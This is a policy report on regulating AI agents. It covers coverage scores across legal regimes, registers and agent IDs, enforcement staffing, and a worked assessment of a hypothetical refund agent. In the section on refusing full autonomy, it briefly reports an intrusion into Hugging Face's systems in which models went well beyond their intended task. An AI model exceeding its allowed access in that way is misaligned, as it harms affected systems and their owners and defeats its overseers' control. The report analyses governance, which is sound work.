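| Inspection and suspension: an authority can examine and stop an agent before proving harm. | Have the authority request a log and order a halt. It should get both within a set time. | Required for general-purpose models in the EU; absent for most agents built on them |

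Every provision the framework would need is already law somewhere, at least in part. But these provisions are spread across separate laws on finance, data protection, consumer rights and AI, and most of those laws don't cover an AI agent that handles refunds.

Darapaneni and colleagues point out that industry-specific laws often go furthest because they regulated a decision before software began to make it. American credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing an applicant, regardless of who or what decided. EU rules on algorithmic trading require investment firms to test their algorithms and apply controls that include trading limits. Legislators could copy that approach for agents that make payments. But it would leave a gap, because the trading rules cover a firm's own algorithm and not the authority the firm passes to an agent that calls on other agents.

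The same book shows why coverage should depend on what a system can do. It describes a hypothetical diagnostic system in a clinic in Karnataka, India, with authority to order follow-up tests. India's medical device rules have no category for a device that schedules tests. The system could comply with those rules and the country's data protection rules and still book a test that the patient had declined.

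A framework may reserve a decision for people for reasons other than software's error rate. The Kerala High Court's 2025 policy bars district courts from using generative tools for decisions or legal reasoning, but allows them for translation and administrative work if someone verifies the results. Even if software decided cases more accurately, a litigant could reasonably want a judge who has to give reasons and answer for them. An accusation of fraud against a customer might need the same protection because it affects how other companies treat that customer, while an ordinary refund does not.

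Responsibility is hardest to assign when several agents act together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* warns that current frameworks can't handle the risks that arise when different companies' agents interact. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a chain of systems from several providers has no provider under the AI Act. This is right about agents that connect only while they are working, but too strong if one company assembles the chain and puts it into service under its own name. One workable rule would make the company that started a task answerable to outsiders for every agent that joined it, so that an outsider would have to identify only one company. That company could then recover its costs from the others.

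The oversight test needs enough planted errors to estimate reviewers' catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, their true catch rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. If they catch six out of ten, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 85%.

There is little evidence about which provisions prevent the most harm. Raji and Bashir reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agents and classified only one as empirical. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that many existing evaluation practices don't suit systems that act over time and pursue open-ended goals. A legal duty to test agents could therefore take effect before there is agreement on what a good test is.

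### Two attempts to score coverage

Darapaneni and colleagues divide an AI system into eight layers and score how well six regimes cover each. A layer gets 0 if no provision covers it, 1 for indirect or voluntary coverage, 2 for a general duty, and 3 for a specific, enforceable duty. The four traditional layers (source data, retrieval, model and output) average 1.9, compared with 1.0 for the other four (memory, agent, action and feedback).

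The six frameworks average 0.3 on the agent layer. The EU AI Act, India's data protection law, China's rules and American law score zero, while NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 score 1 each. None of the six defines how one agent passes authority to another or requires authorisation for each action.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues compare their audit firm's list of risks with 18 frameworks. Twelve of the frameworks have at least one close match for bias and fairness, but only five do for agentic AI. On agentic AI, the EU AI Act and the NIST framework match weakly, and the other 11 don't match at all. In their text, Galdon Clavell and colleagues name only four frameworks with direct coverage, all from 2025 or later, but in their table they also give a close match to AIR 2024, an older catalogue of risks drawn from regulations and company policies.

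Both sources find a gap, but they rank ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act in opposite order. Darapaneni and colleagues score the standard higher because it lists autonomy as a risk factor. Galdon Clavell and colleagues find a weak match in the Act and none in the standard.

The "four of six regimes silent" result also depends on a few judgements. Darapaneni and colleagues publish their reason for each score so that readers can change the scores, and two of the zeros look too low on their own scale. A Chinese framework names agents, so it should get the 1 that they give to voluntary guidance. The American law on electronic contracts covers software agents at least indirectly. Changing both scores to 1 leaves only two regimes at zero and raises the average for the agent layer from 0.33 to 0.67. The choice of regimes matters too, because the six include two voluntary frameworks but not Singapore,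 which has detailed guidance on agents.

Neither method measures how well people are protected. OWASP's list counts as a close match although nobody has to follow it. On the other scale, a specific, enforceable duty scores 3 even if it is too lax to prevent much harm.

### Existing law, amendments or a new law

Regulators can begin with existing laws. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority already treats a business as responsible for its refund agent. According to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the guidance isn't legally binding but helps businesses understand what the regulator expects when it uses its enforcement powers. Relying on existing laws works immediately and needs no definition of an agent. But it mostly applies after harm has occurred, and it can't help the gym customer if no older law gave anyone a duty to that customer.

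Amending the AI Act would allow legislators to add duties that apply before harm occurs, such as payment limits for any system that moves money, and to enforce them through the Act's existing authorities and fines. Darapaneni and colleagues expect the EU to issue guidelines or revise the Act at a scheduled review before it writes a separate law. Guidelines would be faster, but they can only interpret existing duties, so they couldn't create a payment limit. An amendment could, but it would also reopen the Act to bargaining, and the last amendment postponed the Act's most demanding duties.

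A separate law on agents could address delegation and combinations of agents, for which the AI Act has no specific rules. It would need a definition of "agent" that vendors can't avoid by redesigning their software. A definition based on permission to change money, records or property would be easy to verify, but it would also cover a simple script that pays every refund under €20. Covering the script might be sensible, since its mistakes cost customers just as much, but the law would then apply to automated actions in general, not only to those taken by agents.

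### Registers, licences and shared infrastructure

A register records who is responsible for an agent, while a licence is permission to operate it. The case for a register is that victims can't bring a claim against someone they can't identify. In its newsletter, AI Frontiers points out that investigators eventually traced the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI, but that a malicious operator could conceal its involvement. It proposes IDs that link an agent's actions to registered records of the agent's identity and of the person or company it acts for.

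Such a register would depend on shared technical systems. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues describe three that attribute actions to agents and users:

- Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal identity, such as a person or a corporation.
- Certification lets someone make, verify and withdraw claims about an agent, such as which tools it can access or how much autonomy it has.
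- Agent IDs identify individual running agents and link to their credentials.

AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* describes three functions that researchers propose for this infrastructure: attribution, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and addressing harmful actions.

An ID helps only if the services that agents use require it. The Philadelphia police could have identified the source of the false tip at once if their web form had required an ID from every agent. But the form would also have needed a way to recognise an agent that didn't provide one, because criminals won't register voluntarily.

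Licensing would go further by letting an authority refuse an agent before it starts work. That makes sense for an agent that could attack other companies' systems or control a power grid. For refund agents, the delay and cost would probably exceed the harm prevented, especially if each new model or tool needed fresh approval.

### Refusing full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at Hugging Face, rejects the most autonomous systems, arguing that risks to people grow as users cede more control. The systems at the top of its scale can write and run new code. A later intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems supports this concern, since the models involved went well beyond the task their developers intended.

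On that scale, version C isn't fully autonomous, because it works with a fixed set of tools. A wider ban on any system whose decisions take effect without a person's approval would cover it. The retailer would then have to go back to reviewing every decision, which is expensive and still misses many errors. A ban is more convincing for irreversible decisions and for agents whose possible actions nobody can list.

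Legislators can combine the routes, since each suits different problems. Consumer law already gives refund customers most of what they need, and amendments could add limits, logs and a duty to find everyone affected by a fault. Passing authority between companies' agents needs new rules. Licences and bans suit agents that could cause more harm than anyone could compensate.

### Coordination between countries

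Agents often work across borders even if their users don't. Version C might run on a server in Ireland, use an American model and refund a customer in Poland. *Shaping global governance of AI agents* (Signé and Yee Amezaga, Brookings Institution) examines how agents strain existing governance models and what practical oversight should look like. According to Huxiu's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the article, common standards would lower the cost of complying with many national rules. Huxiu adds that any tool call may reach a server abroad, so an agent's authority should also specify the jurisdictions where it may operate.

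Huxiu also reports that the article raises concerns about people whom agents affect without their involvement. If a city lets an agent decide who gets income support, applicants may not know that software made the decision or how to challenge it. Including them in rule-making could reveal such problems, but it would take time, and their concerns may be hard to turn into technical standards.

The non-profit Partnership on AI starts from existing tools, such as international law and non-binding global norms. New institutions face more political resistance. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU backs an initiative by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety, while the United States opposes international regulation. A Polish customer seeking a refund can manage without such a body because the retailer must obey EU consumer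 law, but a company whose systems are attacked by an agent on another continent has more to gain from one.

### Who would enforce the rules

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models, request access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also restrict market access and fine a company just for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

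The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers took effect. Uuk cites a *New York Times* estimate from late September that the office's AI safety unit had about 40 people. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

The office has started to use its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates those requests to 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there were and how the companies had changed their practices. The signatories of an open letter described in the same newsletter object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they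 want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

Hiring more staff at the AI Office wouldn't get version C inspected, because a national authority supervises its vendor. But the arithmetic is similar for any authority. Suppose an authority has 36 inspectors who each work 220 days a year, and a full inspection takes one inspector 20 days. It could inspect 396 agents a year, so a country with 10,000 agents would need about 25 years to inspect them all. With 160 inspectors, it would still need nearly six years.

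With shorter tests of half a day each, the same 36 people could check 15,840 agents a year. In each test, an inspector could attempt a payment above the cap, request one log and order a halt. Inspectors would learn less about each agent, but they would find a missing payment limit. They could reserve full inspections for agents that fail the short test or that could do severe harm.

The US Federal Trade Commission has used its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, without waiting for a law on agents. CBS News reported that in October 2026 the agency confirmed it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies. But a subpoena only gathers evidence, and consumer protection law may offer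 little to someone who isn't a consumer of the company's products, such as the temporary warehouse worker.

### Version C assessed

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) says that organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be authorised to do. Huxiu describes a profile from the Forum that records capability and authority separately, along with the agent's owner, the points where people intervene, and evidence from monitoring and tests. Separating capability from authority is also useful for refunds.

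Suppose the retailer sells only in the EU. Version C can read orders, write to customers, pay refunds, and issue store credit or replacement goods. It may decide on its own claims of up to €100. The table compares Version C's controls with the ten provisions and shows what the law requires for ordinary refunds.

| Provision | Finding | Result | Legal duty for ordinary refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The retailer reassesses the agent whenever it gains a tool or a higher limit. | Met | None |
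| Reserved decisions | An employee decides claims above €100 and any account closure. Software blocks changes to bank details. | Met | Only for significant refusals |
| Accountable party | The finance manager answers for the agent. Nobody has settled who answers if it deals with a customer's own agent. | Partly met | The retailer owes the refund; no rule for combinations |
| Limits on authority | The payment service rejects refunds above €100 and stops linked refunds at €5,000 a day. Store credit doesn't count toward the limit. | Partly met | None |
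| Oversight | An employee reviews 500 selected cases a month. Nobody has measured how many errors the employee catches. | Partly met | Only for significant refusals |
| Evidence | The vendor replaced the model last month and has tested only the model, without its tools. | Not met | None specific to agents |
| Records | In a trial, a new employee used the log to find the search that caused a wrongful refusal. | Met | No duty to keep an action log |
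| Incident reports | Staff check flagged payments within a working day. The vendor has no duty to report faults it finds at other shops. | Partly met | Personal data breaches only |
| Redress | A trained employee can reverse any refusal, but nobody searches for other customers with the same problem. | Partly met | The refund itself; human review only for significant refusals |
| Inspection and suspension | A manager can cut off the payment tool at once. No authority has a specific power to inspect refund agents before they cause harm. | Partly met | General consumer law powers |

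Adding up the results would hide the most urgent problem. The controls outside the model still work, but the retailer doesn't know whether the new model applies the returns policy correctly. The retailer should go back to the previous model or have employees approve every refund and refusal until it has tested the new one on whole tasks. The cost of full approval gives the retailer a good reason to finish the tests quickly.

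Some of the other repairs are simple. The retailer can count store credit toward the daily limit, and it can search the log for similar cases whenever an employee reverses a refusal. It should plant errors among the 500 reviewed cases before it considers raising the €100 cap. The vendor's contract has to include the duty to warn other shops, and regulators will probably have to settle the question of customers' own agents.

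If the retailer also sold in the UK, the missing tests could create a legal risk. The Competition and Markets Authority warns that a business may break the law if it doesn't check that its supplier took appropriate steps to train the agent to comply with consumer law.

The last column would change most if version C also granted instalment credit, because the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to new credit agents from December 2027. The retailer would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights using a template that the Commission has published in draft and opened for comment until 15 January 2027.
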